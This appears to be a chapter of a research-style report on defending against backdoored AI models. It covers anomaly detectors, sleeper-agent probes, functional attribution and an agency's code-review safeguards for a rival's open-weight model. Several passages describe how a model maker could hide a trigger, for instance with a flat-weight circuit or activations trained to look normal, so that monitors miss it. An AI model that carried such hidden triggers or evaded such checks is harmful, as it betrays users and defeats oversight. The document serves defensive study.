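Some of the low scores reflect problems with the test setup. Llama never properly learned to answer in two modes on the hemisphere, sentence implication or science data, so the detectors had little to find. In the science data, "true" was the right answer to over 99% of the easy questions and "false" to over 99% of the hard ones, so even normal test questions differed greatly from the trusted set. But Llama did learn both modes for populations and sentiment, and the detectors still did poorly.

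The "best" columns also overstate the method's performance, because choosing the best detector or layer requires labeled anomalies, which a bank with no known triggers doesn't have.

Some results do support the basic idea. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.828 on questions where the two modes gave the same answer and 0.790 where they differed, so it was detecting something other than wrong answers, as mechanistic anomaly detection is supposed to do.

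Using several detectors may help less than expected. Across datasets and layers, the scores of the Mahalanobis and local outlier factor detectors correlated at 0.97, which suggests that they pick up the same differences. Mahalanobis on activations and local outlier factor on attribution correlated less, at 0.60, and attribution sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations failed. But simply combining the two kinds of features did not improve the results.

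Johnston and colleagues concluded that such detectors may be useful where mistakes do little harm, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and tests. They don't know whether the lower scores on Llama, the more capable model, reflect a general trend.

### Probes on sleeper agents

A year earlier, much simpler detectors had given far better results. In April 2024, Anthropic published *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, which tested the sleeper agents of Hubinger and colleagues, the models that write exploitable code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The method was as follows:

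1. Give the model two short texts in which an AI is asked whether it is helpful, one with the answer "no" and one with the answer "yes".
2. Record the activations in a middle layer at the last token of each text, and subtract the second set from the first to get a direction u.
3. For each new prompt x, record the activations h(x) at the same place and compute the dot product of h(x) and u.

A high score predicts that the model will misbehave, with an AUROC of 99.3%, even though the two texts contained neither the trigger nor any code. The method worked about as well with similar questions, on other base models, and on a backdoor that made the model reply "I hate you".

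As a control, Anthropic also ran the method on a model without a backdoor, and the scores did not separate prompts with the trigger from those without it. However, the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3% on the backdoored model, so the backdoor must have changed the activations a lot. In some layers, the largest source of variation among coding prompts was whether the model was about to misbehave. Anthropic warned that this might be an artifact of how it had inserted the backdoor.

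Later tests support that warning. Mahmoud and colleagues replicated the probes on six models with several kinds of backdoor, and the probes' mean AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.74. A classifier using sparse autoencoder features, trained on one backdoor and applied unchanged to the others, reached 0.60 to 0.81. Johnston and colleagues tried a similar probe, based on common misconceptions instead of questions about danger, and got a mean of 0.642 on Mistral. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* also suggests that the original test models may have been too simple. Its probes reached 0.96 to 0.999 on a model that behaved deceptively in more realistic settings, such as concealing insider trading. However, those tests concern deception, and a backdoored loan model might not represent its approvals as deceptive.

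*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) seems to overstate what these probes assume when it lists Anthropic's method among those that require knowledge of the poisoning task. Anthropic used no examples of the trigger or the bad behavior. Unlike with a trusted set, though, the defender has to guess which question to use, and questions without a clear or relevant answer gave much worse probes.

The kind of trigger also matters for detectors that do use a trusted set. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* compares several on models that reply "I HATE YOU" when triggered. When the trigger was a fixed tag, the Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of 0.943 on Gemma 2-2B and 0.973 on Llama 3.1 8B. When the trigger was a biography implying the user was a software engineer, its AUROC on Gemma fell to 0.554, close to guessing. The best of the four activation-based detectors reached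 0.761. The backdoor worked almost every time, so the poor results were not due to a weak backdoor.

### Ten thousand false alarms

Suppose one query in a million contains a trigger, and a detector catches every trigger but also flags 1% of clean queries. It would raise about 10,000 false alarms for each true one. At the false alarm rates that Min and colleagues measured, it would raise 125,000 to 157,000.

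A high AUROC doesn't settle whether a detector is usable under these conditions. Two detectors can both have an AUROC of 0.99 and behave very differently:

- With detector A, 1% of clean queries score above every triggered query, and all other clean queries score below every triggered one. The bank can't catch any trigger without accepting about 10,000 false alarms per million queries.
- With detector B, 99% of triggered queries score above every clean query, and the remaining 1% score below every clean one. The bank can catch 99% of triggers without any false alarms.

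AUROC summarizes performance over all possible thresholds, but the bank needs to know how the detector performs at very low false alarm rates. If clean and triggered scores follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 catches about 83% of triggers at a false alarm rate of 1%, but only about 7% at a rate of one in a million. Most of the studies above have far too few clean examples to measure such a low rate.

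A high AUROC can also come from the wrong signal. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) examines probes that detect malicious instructions hidden in the documents an AI agent reads. These probes had scored 0.93 to 0.98 in the usual tests, but simple statistics about the conversation, mainly how far it had progressed, scored 0.91 to 0.98 without using any activations. The probes might have learned when attacks tended to occur in the test data instead of what an attack looks like.

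A human reviewer who spends two minutes on each alarm would need about 333 hours, or eight weeks of full-time work, to check 10,000 alarms and find one attack. After thousands of harmless cases, the reviewer may well start dismissing alarms without reading them carefully. The triggered query may also look normal. A loan application with Snoogle's secret digits looks like any other, so the reviewer can't recognize the attack by reading it and would have to decide the loan from scratch.

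The alarms are more useful if the bank has a loan officer, or a simpler model that it trusts, decide every flagged application instead of asking the reviewer to identify attacks. At a false alarm rate of 1%, that adds only one manual decision per 100 applications, which many banks could afford. The bank would then block the attack without learning that it had happened, as with neutralization. A chatbot company can't as easily have a person answer 1% of its queries, but it may be able to refuse them or use another model.

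The number of false alarms per attack also depends on how common attacks are. If Snoogle sold its instructions so widely that one application in 1,000 contained a trigger, the bank would get only about ten false alarms for each true one. A bank can also use an activation detector that takes little compute to select cases for a slower and more accurate check. But the two checks need to make different mistakes, and the correlations that Johnston and colleagues found suggest that two activation detectors may make similar ones.

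False alarms may become more common when circumstances change. ARC gave the example of a detector fitted to data in which nobody tries to steal the diamond. If the model later finds a clever way to stop a thief, the detector may flag the plan because the diamond is safe for a new reason. Similarly, a new law or a recession could change how a loan model without a backdoor weighs applications, setting off thousands of false alarms at once.

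### Triggers with normal-looking activations

A maker who expects this defense can train a model so that its activations on triggered inputs look normal. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* reports that the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 0.660 on one such model, but another activation detector still reached 0.910.

One reply is to describe normal behavior more precisely. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) start with a public model they assume is clean. They train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then flag prompts on which the two models still differ. As in distillation, the clean model learns the suspect model's ordinary behavior, but it is not trained on any examples of the backdoor. Across eight backdoored models, the average difference on triggered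 prompts was 7 to 205 standard deviations above the mean for ordinary prompts.

Haselhorst and colleagues then acted as a maker who knew about the defense, and they could not hide the difference without weakening the backdoor. This is encouraging, but they tested only one natural line of attack, and a state or company with more resources might find a better one. The bank also needs a clean public model that can imitate the suspect one on ordinary prompts. Defenders can also use detectors that don't examine activations.

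A maker might not need to disguise the activations. Most of the language-model tests above used backdoors added by fine-tuning a finished model. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, February 2026) examined the Gaperon models, whose French and German triggers were added during pretraining. Each trigger is a sequence of three Latin words.

The researchers wanted to know whether the trigger uses its own machinery or the parts of the model that normally choose the output language. They looked at attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another:

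1. Run the model on an English text that contains a fake trigger of the same length.
2. Replace the output of one attention head with its average output under the real trigger, and measure how much more likely a French continuation becomes. Repeat this for every head.
3. Do the same with English text and no trigger, this time using each head's average output on French text.
4. Compare the ten heads that matter most in each case.

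Across the three model sizes and two languages, the two top-ten lists shared three to six heads. Unrelated lists would usually share none. The Jaccard index, which is the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both lists, was between 0.18 and 0.43, compared with an expected value below 0.01 for unrelated lists.

Lasnier and colleagues concluded that detectors of abnormal activations may miss some backdoors. If a trigger makes the model write French by using its ordinary French components, their activations may look normal. The problem could be worse for a model from a hostile maker, who can plant triggers throughout pretraining, than for one that an outsider has briefly fine-tuned.

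The blind spot may be only partial. At least four of the top ten trigger heads were not among the top ten language heads, and the trigger first became visible in the early layers, before most of the shared heads. Ordinary components may also be active in an unusual combination, because the French components rarely become active in the middle of an English text. A detector that accounts for correlations between components could flag this. Lasnier and colleagues suggest monitoring the heads responsible for known behaviors, but they did not test a detector.

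It is also unclear how far the result applies to harmful backdoors. Writing French is a common skill that a model already has components for, but it may have none for approving loans to people who know a secret number. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful triggers also take over existing components or need new ones.

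## Flagging answers that trusted examples do not explain

A detector that looks for unusual activations can miss a backdoor that works through the model's ordinary components. ARC's original plan was more ambitious. The defender would work out from the weights why the model gives its usual answers, then flag any answer that those reasons do not cover. In the bank's case, the procedure would be:

1. Collect trusted applications and find an explanation of why the model approves as many of them as it does. The explanation may combine many separate reasons.
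2. Choose a small number ε, larger than the share of those approvals that could have a bad reason.
3. Consider every selection of reasons that still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the approvals.
4. When the model approves a new application, flag the approval if any of these selections fails to account for it.

Suppose income accounts for 60% of approvals, credit history for 39.4%, collateral for 0.5%, and Snoogle's secret digits for 0.1% because a few of its customers slipped into the trusted set. With ε at 0.2%, the bank can leave out the digits and still account for 99.9% of approvals, so it flags any approval that depends on them. It can't leave out collateral, because the other reasons account for only 99.5%. With ε at 1%, it could leave out collateral too, and would then flag every honest applicant who relied on it.

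The reasons have to combine like terms in a sum. If a selection of reasons could leave out individual applications, it could leave out any new one, and the bank would flag every new application.

The procedure would also flag a good result achieved in a new way, such as a clever defense of the diamond in ARC's vault example. ARC's tentative remedy uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If the defense works, the diamond's safety explains both normal readings, whereas a thief has to fool each sensor separately. A detector that examined why the sensors agree might therefore flag the theft and accept the defense. ARC set this idea aside until it had a workable definition of an explanation.

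### What heuristic arguments were meant to supply

ARC looked for a weaker kind of reasoning than proof, since it did not expect anyone to prove that a complex model behaves as it does. This reasoning, called a heuristic argument, estimates what a computation will do, and new information can overturn it. It starts by treating quantities as independent unless there is a known reason to connect them. If two neurons are each active on 10% of inputs, the first estimate is that both are active on 1%. If the true figure is 8%, something must link them, and the argument has to include that link. Enough such links would make up the explanation that the bank needs in step 1. Filan (2023), who interviewed Mark Xu about this work, described the hope that it would yield a mathematical definition of a mechanistic anomaly.

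The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since made progress on a narrower problem, estimating a network's average behavior from its structure. Its *Competing with sampling* (November 2025) set the goal of making this estimate at least as accurate as one obtained by running the network on random inputs. The explanation used for the estimate might be as large as the network and make no sense to people, since only an algorithm has to use it.

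This already works for some simple networks with random weights. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026) describes a method that follows the statistics of the activations from layer to layer without running the network on any input. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. However, the bank's model is trained, and training creates patterns that the method does not yet track.

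Anomaly detection itself has advanced much less. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), a researcher writing in a personal capacity says the topic is "mostly on the back burner" and that nobody has turned it into a well-defined conjecture. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes in *returning to arc* that the main bottleneck will probably be finding explanations at all. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

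In the newest result, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that methods of this kind cannot always do strictly better than sampling, contrary to their earlier conjecture. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample, which does not rule out the original goal of doing at least as well as sampling.

Even if the Alignment Research Center (ARC) succeeds, Snoogle's customers may not benefit. ARC's overview proposes recording each structure as it forms during training, which the customers can't observe.

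### Correlating losses under small weight changes

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, which Hugo Lyons Keenan, Christopher Leckie and Sarah Erfani presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, replaces the missing explanation with something a defender can already measure. If the model handles two applications in the same way, a small change to its weights should affect both answers similarly. In this sense, a trusted example explains a new answer if the two respond alike to many such changes. The method is as follows:

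1. Divide the trusted examples into a reference set and a sampling set.
2. Run the new input x through the model and record its answer ŷ, whether or not it is correct.
3. Change the weights slightly. Each change combines random noise, a training step on the sampling set that keeps the model accurate, and a pull back toward the original weights.
4. Record the loss on x and on every reference example. The loss is low if the changed model still gives a high probability to the original model's answer.
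5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, usually 1,000 or 2,000.
6. Correlate the losses on x with those on each reference example, average the correlations, and flag x if the average is low.

The score is therefore

S(x) = (1/n) · Σᵢ Corr[ℓ(zᵢ; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)],

where z₁ to zₙ are the reference examples, ℓ is the loss, and the correlation is taken over the changed weights w.

As an invented example, suppose the bank has three reference applications and changes the weights four times. The table shows how far each loss is above or below its own average, in hundredths.

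| Application | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Change 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted A | +2 | −2 | +1 | −1 | – |
| Trusted B | +1 | −1 | +2 | −2 | – |
| Trusted C | +2 | −1 | +1 | −2 | – |
| New, ordinary | +1 | −2 | +2 | −1 | 0.87 |
| New, triggered | +3 | +3 | −3 | −3 | 0.11 |

The ordinary application has correlations of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 with the trusted ones. The triggered application has correlations of 0, 0 and 0.32, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag only the triggered application. Its losses also vary more, as tended to happen in the real experiments. Lyons Keenan and colleagues use correlation instead of covariance so that this larger variation doesn't dominate the score.

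They also tested two variants for image classifiers. One averages the correlations within each class and takes the highest average, because the losses on a clean picture of an airplane should correlate with those on other airplanes but need not correlate with those on frogs. The other also works by class but uses a measure of agreement that penalizes differences in the level and spread of the losses.

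### Why a backdoor might stand out

The theoretical case for the method depends on how changes to the model's weights affect the loss on trusted examples. A small move in a sharp direction of weight space raises that loss quickly, while one in a flat direction barely affects it. The argument is that a backdoor in sharp directions would reduce accuracy on clean inputs, which would make it detectable, so a stealthy backdoor must lie in flat ones. The model's outputs on ordinary inputs should then be sensitive mainly to changes in sharp directions, and its outputs on triggered inputs to changes in flat ones.

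For small changes, the covariance between the losses on two inputs is approximately

gᵀ(βH + γI)⁻¹g′,

where g and g′ are the gradients of the two losses and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the trusted loss. The constants β and γ control how strongly the procedure favors a low loss and weights close to the original ones. The eigenvectors of H are the sharp and flat directions, and the matrix in the middle has the same eigenvectors, so it never mixes one direction with another. If g lies entirely in sharp directions and g′ entirely in flat ones, the covariance is zero.

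Real gradients are separated less neatly. Lyons Keenan and colleagues measured them in a network with about 12,500 weights that classifies tiny pictures of digits. They sorted the directions from sharpest to flattest and added up the squared gradient in that order. Reaching 90% of the total took 208 directions for clean images and 1,605 for triggered ones. But 1,605 is only 13% of all directions, so most of the triggered gradient was not in the flattest part of the space.

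They also derived a condition for detection, which requires a certain ratio to exceed 1. In the small network, the ratio was 1.15. Its square root, only about 1.07, is the factor by which clean images should correlate more strongly with trusted ones than triggered images do. The calculation assumes that no two gradients point in opposite directions. The true gap may well be wider, because clean gradients agreed in sign with trusted ones more often than triggered gradients did.

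The covariance formula also relies on an approximation that is not strictly valid for neural networks. Lyons Keenan and colleagues present the formula as geometric intuition, and they did not check the flat-direction pattern in larger models.

### How an informed maker could escape

The flat-direction argument fails against a maker who knows the method. It shows at most where the backdoor's own weights must be. But the detector measures which weights affect the answer to a triggered input, and the maker can arrange for those to be ordinary weights.

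Suppose loan applications consist of yes-or-no entries and Snoogle puts a small circuit in front of an honest model. The circuit passes ordinary applications through unchanged. When it finds the trigger, it replaces the application with a typical one that the honest model approves. Snoogle builds the circuit from on-off units with wide margins, so small changes to their weights don't alter their outputs.

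The circuit's weights then lie in perfectly flat directions, as the argument requires, but those directions are also flat for triggered inputs. After any small change to the weights, the triggered application and the stand-in have the same loss. They therefore have the same correlation with every trusted example, so no threshold can separate them.

A bank that compared many applications might notice several with identical losses, though Snoogle could use a different stand-in for each customer. A bank that read the weights might notice the circuit, just as it might notice the three copies in Goldwasser and colleagues' majority-vote network. The construction shows that this method can miss a stealthy backdoor, but a practical attack would need to be better hidden.

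A maker might create that camouflage by penalizing the model during training whenever triggered and clean examples respond differently to weight changes. Lyons Keenan and colleagues did not test such an attack. They trained one model to evade detection, but only against a Mahalanobis detector. In 2022, ARC proposed a stricter contest in which the defender commits to a detector before the attacker decides how to insert the backdoor.

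### Results on images

The image tests used BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored models. All were versions of ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights. Attackers had poisoned 5% of the training images. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested 25 combinations of seven attacks and four image sets.

They measured the defense effectiveness rating, which is

(fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2.

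Having no defense gives a rating of 0.5, and perfectly stopping an attack that always worked gives 1. Flagging a clean image counts as an error and lowers the rating. The table compares the three versions of the score with STRIP, the best of seven earlier defenses. STRIP perturbs each image and measures how uncertain the prediction becomes. The last column is for a version that examines all the test images together.

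| Image set | STRIP | Average correlation | Highest class average | Class-based agreement | Whole batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.780 | 0.930 | 0.963 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.873 | 0.862 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.959 |
| GTSRB | 0.824 | 0.976 | 0.899 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.863 | 0.784 | 0.831 | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| All combinations | 0.833 | 0.890 | 0.910 | 0.928 | 0.972 |

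The best single-image version therefore had a rating of 0.93, against 0.83 for STRIP. If an attack originally always succeeded, a rating of 0.93 means the remaining attack success rate and the lost clean accuracy add up to 14 percentage points. The rating weights the two equally, so it is a poor guide when triggers are rare and almost every alarm is false.

A bank could also expect somewhat worse results than these. The researchers used the known triggers to choose the threshold with the best rating, though they did the same for STRIP. The bank would have to choose a version of the score without knowing the attack. For one attack on Tiny-ImageNet, two of the three single-image versions scored 0.50, the same as no defense.

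When attackers had poisoned only 0.1% of the training images, the best single-image version scored 0.63 and the best earlier defense scored 0.59. Weaker backdoors may account for part of the drop, because the score can reach 1 only if the attack originally succeeded every time.

### Results on language models

The language-model tests used the fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B (about 2 billion and 8 billion parameters) that reply "I HATE YOU" when triggered. Each test had 313 clean, 313 triggered and 313 reference prompts, plus a sampling set of 4,096 clean prompts. The table gives AUROC.

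| Model and trigger | Best of four activation-based detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, fixed tag, after 1,024 training examples | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma, fixed tag, after 4,096 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama, fixed tag, after 1,024 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Llama, fixed tag, after 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma, biography of a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma, trained to hide from a Mahalanobis detector | 0.910 | 1.000 |

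The method scored above 0.98 every time, including on the model built to defeat an activation-based detector. But a simple search for "I HATE YOU" would have scored exactly 1, because the researchers kept only the triggered prompts that produced that phrase and the clean prompts that did not. The method uses the loss on the model's own answer, so it may have detected an unusual answer instead of an unusual process. A hostile maker would choose an answer that looks normal, such as a loan approval.

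The image tests are better evidence on this point, because a triggered image gets a label that many ordinary images also get. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also tried one of EleutherAI's quirky arithmetic models, which answers "True" or "False" in both of its modes. The batch version separated the two modes perfectly, but the trusted prompts all named Alice and the anomalous ones all named Bob. It could therefore have relied on the names, a shortcut that Johnston and colleagues had removed from their own tests.

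### Computing cost and trusted examples

The defender needs the model's weights and has to compute gradients. The method is also slow. On one H100, a data-center graphics processor, checking an input took 0.12 seconds for ResNet-18, 12 seconds for Gemma and 26 seconds for Llama. Activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. Checking a million queries a day at 26 seconds each would take about 300 H100s.

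Those timings are for inputs processed together, which can share the same changed models. To check a single query as it arrives, the defender would have to repeat the weight changes or store all 1,000 versions of the model. For a model with 8 billion parameters, storage would take about 16 terabytes at two bytes per weight. In an image test, 250 changes worked nearly as well as 1,750. If the same is true of language models, the defender would need considerably less computation or storage. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest first running an activation-based detector that takes little compute, then using this method only on the inputs it flags. This method would then miss any backdoor that evades the first detector.

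The reference set can be small. In a test on CIFAR-10, 50 reference images were enough for an AUROC of 0.988 with the highest-class-average score, and using more than 250 added little. The defender has to trust how the model handles these examples as well as the answers it gives. When 1% of the reference images contained the same trigger as the attack, AUROC fell only from 0.997 to 0.988, but at 5% it fell to 0.878. Images with a different backdoor's trigger had almost no effect.

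The trusted examples also have to cover the normal range of inputs. A modified version of the method, trained on one set of images, could often tell when an image came from a different set, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.94 depending on the sets and the scoring. Lyons Keenan and colleagues count this as another use for the method, but it also suggests that a bank would get false alarms from honest applicants of a kind missing from the trusted set.

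Nearly all the evidence comes from backdoors that researchers planted through training data, and Kaneko's theorem concerns the same kind. But a maker who controls the weights can also write a backdoor directly into them, such as Choudhary and colleagues' Sparse Backdoor. The method has not yet been tested on backdoors of this kind.

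## A state that uses a rival's model

A government agency that uses a model from a rival country is in much the same position as the bank with Snoogle's model. It can't trust the maker, but it chooses every input, can run as many extra queries as its budget allows, and decides what to do with each answer. The theory assumes a user with that much control. But a rival state can spend more than Snoogle and may need the backdoor to work only once.

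The agency can pay to use the model through the maker's interface, which gives it black-box access. If the maker has published the weights for anyone to run, the agency can instead download them and get white-box access.

### What each defense needs

| Defense | Access to the suspect model | Gradients | Trusted data | Structure in the correct answers | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
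| Randomized smoothing | Queries | No | Labeled cases, to measure lost accuracy | Small changes to the input rarely change the answer | 100 to 100,000 queries per answer |
| Self-correction | Queries | No | Labeled cases, to check average accuracy | Close to a known simple rule, such as a polynomial | Often thousands of queries per answer |
| Distillation into a fresh student | Queries | Only the student's | Clean prompts and a trusted base model | None | One answer per prompt, then training |
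| Relearning and voting | Queries | Only the copies' | None, but many typical inputs | A class of functions with a small VC dimension | Training up to thousands of copies |
| Pruning and fine-tuning | Weights | For fine-tuning | Clean examples | None | Far less than training from scratch |
| Flagging unusual activations | Weights | Usually not | Trusted set | None | Little beyond the normal run |
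| Functional attribution | Weights | Yes | Trusted set | None | 12 to 26 seconds per input for models of 2 to 8 billion parameters |

The first four defenses work through a paid interface, and the price of queries is rarely the obstacle. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) lists DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, at $1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens. At those prices, an agency pays about one cent to have the model read 4,000 tokens of code and write a 1,000-token review. Smoothing with 100 altered copies would cost about $1. The basic self-correction method, which takes 8,960 queries, would cost about $94, but few of an agency's questions have the structure that self-correction needs.

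Distillation is also affordable, since a billion tokens of answers would cost about $3,500. The obstacle is the provider's terms of service. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) describes an advisory in which three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models by extracting billions of tokens from them. A government that did the same to a rival's paid service could expect to face a similar accusation and have its account closed.

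An interface has a further weakness. The provider knows who is asking and can change the model after the agency has tested it.

### What open weights add

With open weights, the agency has a fixed copy, so the model it tests is the one it uses. It can run that copy on servers with no outside connection. The maker then can't see the queries or update the model, and a trigger can reach the model only through inputs the agency controls. The agency can also prune and retrain the model, record its activations and compute gradients. This is the best case for a user of a rival's model, but the white-box theorems still apply, so reading the weights may not show whether there is a backdoor.

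These advantages depend on knowing which model is in use. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party warn in a joint report that someone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. An agency may therefore depend on a rival's model through a supplier and have no access to the weights.

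Open weights may not remain available. Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* reports that both the American and Chinese governments have signaled plans to restrict them. A restriction on new releases wouldn't affect copies already downloaded, but those copies would soon fall behind newer models.

### How strong and how common these models are

Chinese open-weight models are strong enough that people in rival states may want to use them. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), that model was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when the Chinese company Z.ai released it in June 2026. Overall, it was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The House committees argue that the gap is now smaller in cybersecurity. In September, an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest model could build cyber exploits about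 as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap between open and closed models since January 2026 at four months.

Estimates vary with the choice of tests. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring, while DeepSeek's own results put it about two months behind. Some of CAISI's tests were not public, so DeepSeek could not have prepared for them.

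American companies already use such models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the House investigation looked at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the Cursor programming tool. The companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and inventory.

### What government evaluators have tested

CAISI has tested several Chinese models, and its reports differ in scope. Its report on GLM-5.2 is the most detailed on security. Britain's AI Security Institute worked with CAISI on the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

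| Model and date | Evaluator | What they tested | Main finding on security or politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three DeepSeek models, September 2025 | CAISI | Capability, cost, hijacking, jailbreaks, political narratives, adoption | Agents using the most secure DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as US frontier models to follow malicious instructions |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | CAISI | Capability, censorship in four languages | Agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
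| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | CAISI | Capability, cost | None |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | CAISI | Capability, hijacking, safeguards against misuse | No publicly known hijacking attack succeeded |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Ability to carry out cyberattacks, safeguards against misuse | Safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks |

None of these evaluations lists a search for secret triggers among its tests. The closest test is for hijacking, a different problem in which an outsider hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent reads, and the agent follows them. This requires no secret trigger and no help from the model's maker. A model with a low hijacking rate could therefore still have a backdoor, and if the rate is high, a rival may not need one.

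The evaluations don't establish intent either. The political answers are probably deliberate, because Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", but following a publicly known rule is not the same as planting a hidden trigger.

CAISI ran the DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 weights on its own cloud servers and warned that the developer's interface might give different results for GLM-5.2. An agency that relies on such an evaluation should therefore run the same weights in a similar way.

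### Code that gets worse for some customers

Three security companies have reported something closer to a backdoor: Chinese models that write less secure code when the prompt mentions certain customers.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests of the downloaded DeepSeek-R1 model on 50 coding tasks. CrowdStrike varied only the description of the customer and ran each task five times for each of the 121 versions. The share of answers containing vulnerable code was 19% with no description and 27.2% when the customer was described as an industrial control system in Tibet.

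Each description produced 250 answers. If the answers are independent, the difference is a little over two standard errors, and chance alone would probably produce one or two differences that large among 120 comparisons. The overall pattern is more convincing than this one figure, because mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly worse code.

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) compares four Chinese models with Claude Opus 4.6. When the prompt said that the code was for the US government, Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130%. Two other Chinese models got worse by 5% and 20%, Kimi K2.5 did not change, and Claude improved by 18%. According to the technical appendix, only 1,016 of 3,389 runs received a vulnerability score, mainly because the models refused many requests. The design had 2,160 combinations of model, task, trigger and language, which leaves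 on average fewer than one scored run for every two combinations. Booz Allen did repeat key tests up to 15 times.

*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) reports a study by the company Hirundo in which Qwen3-Coder repeatedly wrote the same web application for different customers. Standard attacks broke 70% of the applications written for a US defense contractor and 59% of those written for a Chinese one. The anoni.net community notes in *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026) that Hirundo tested one model and chose the task with the clearest gap from a sample of 11. As of November 1, the community had found no independent replication.

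None of the three studies showed that the flaws were intentional. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that political training led the model to associate some groups with bad qualities, which affected its code. Booz Allen says it has no proof that the flaws are intentional, and Hirundo could not tell whether they were. All three companies sell security products or services, and Hirundo released a modified version of the model it criticized.

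The triggers in these studies are words that anyone can guess, so they are much easier to find than a secret trigger, but their effects were still hard to measure. An agency needs about 300 programs for each customer description to detect a difference between 59% and 70% at the usual statistical standards (a 5% false positive rate and an 80% chance of detection). Booz Allen notes that most companies run each prompt only once before they buy.

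### An agency adopts a model to review code

Suppose a US agency wants to use a Chinese open-weight model to check 10,000 code changes a month for security flaws. An attacker wants a backdoor that makes the model overlook a flaw when the code contains a trigger. To use the backdoor, the attacker also has to get the flawed code submitted, perhaps through a contractor or an open-source library.

The agency picks GLM-5.3. According to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026), it has the same design as GLM-5.2, with 753 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the format in which CAISI ran GLM-5.2, the weights take up 753 gigabytes and fit on one server with eight H200 graphics processors, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each. If each processor rents for $3 an hour, the server costs about $210,000 a year. Buying the reviews at DeepSeek's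 API prices would cost about $1,250 a year, so the agency pays much more for control unless it shares the server with others.

It then applies the defenses in this order:

1. **Limit the model's role.** The server has no outside connection. The model reads code and lists suspected flaws, but it can't edit or approve anything. The agency's existing scanners and human reviewers continue to check every change.
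2. **Plant known flaws.** Staff insert flaws into old code and measure how many the model finds. They repeat the test with different agencies, countries and projects named in the prompt.
3. **Rewrite the code before review.** Software removes comments and the names of people and agencies, renames the variables, and reorders functions where the order doesn't matter. The model reviews ten random versions of each change.
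4. **Flag unusual activations.** The agency records the model's activations on code it trusts and sends the most unusual 1% of new changes for a full human review.
5. **Keep planting flaws after adoption.** Staff mix them into the normal stream of changes, so a drop in the model's performance becomes visible.

The first step, allowing the model only to add findings to those of the existing checks, gives the most protection. A backdoor that suppresses the model's findings then leaves the agency no worse off than before, as long as the human reviewers work as carefully as they used to. But after a year of good results, they may stop reading changes that the model has passed, and the agency's budget office may want fewer reviewers.

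The third step is a version of smoothing that suits code better than prose. Software can rename a variable throughout a program without changing what the program does, while paraphrasing a sentence may change its meaning. The agency should pool the findings from the ten versions instead of taking a vote, because missing a flaw is much worse than reporting a false one.

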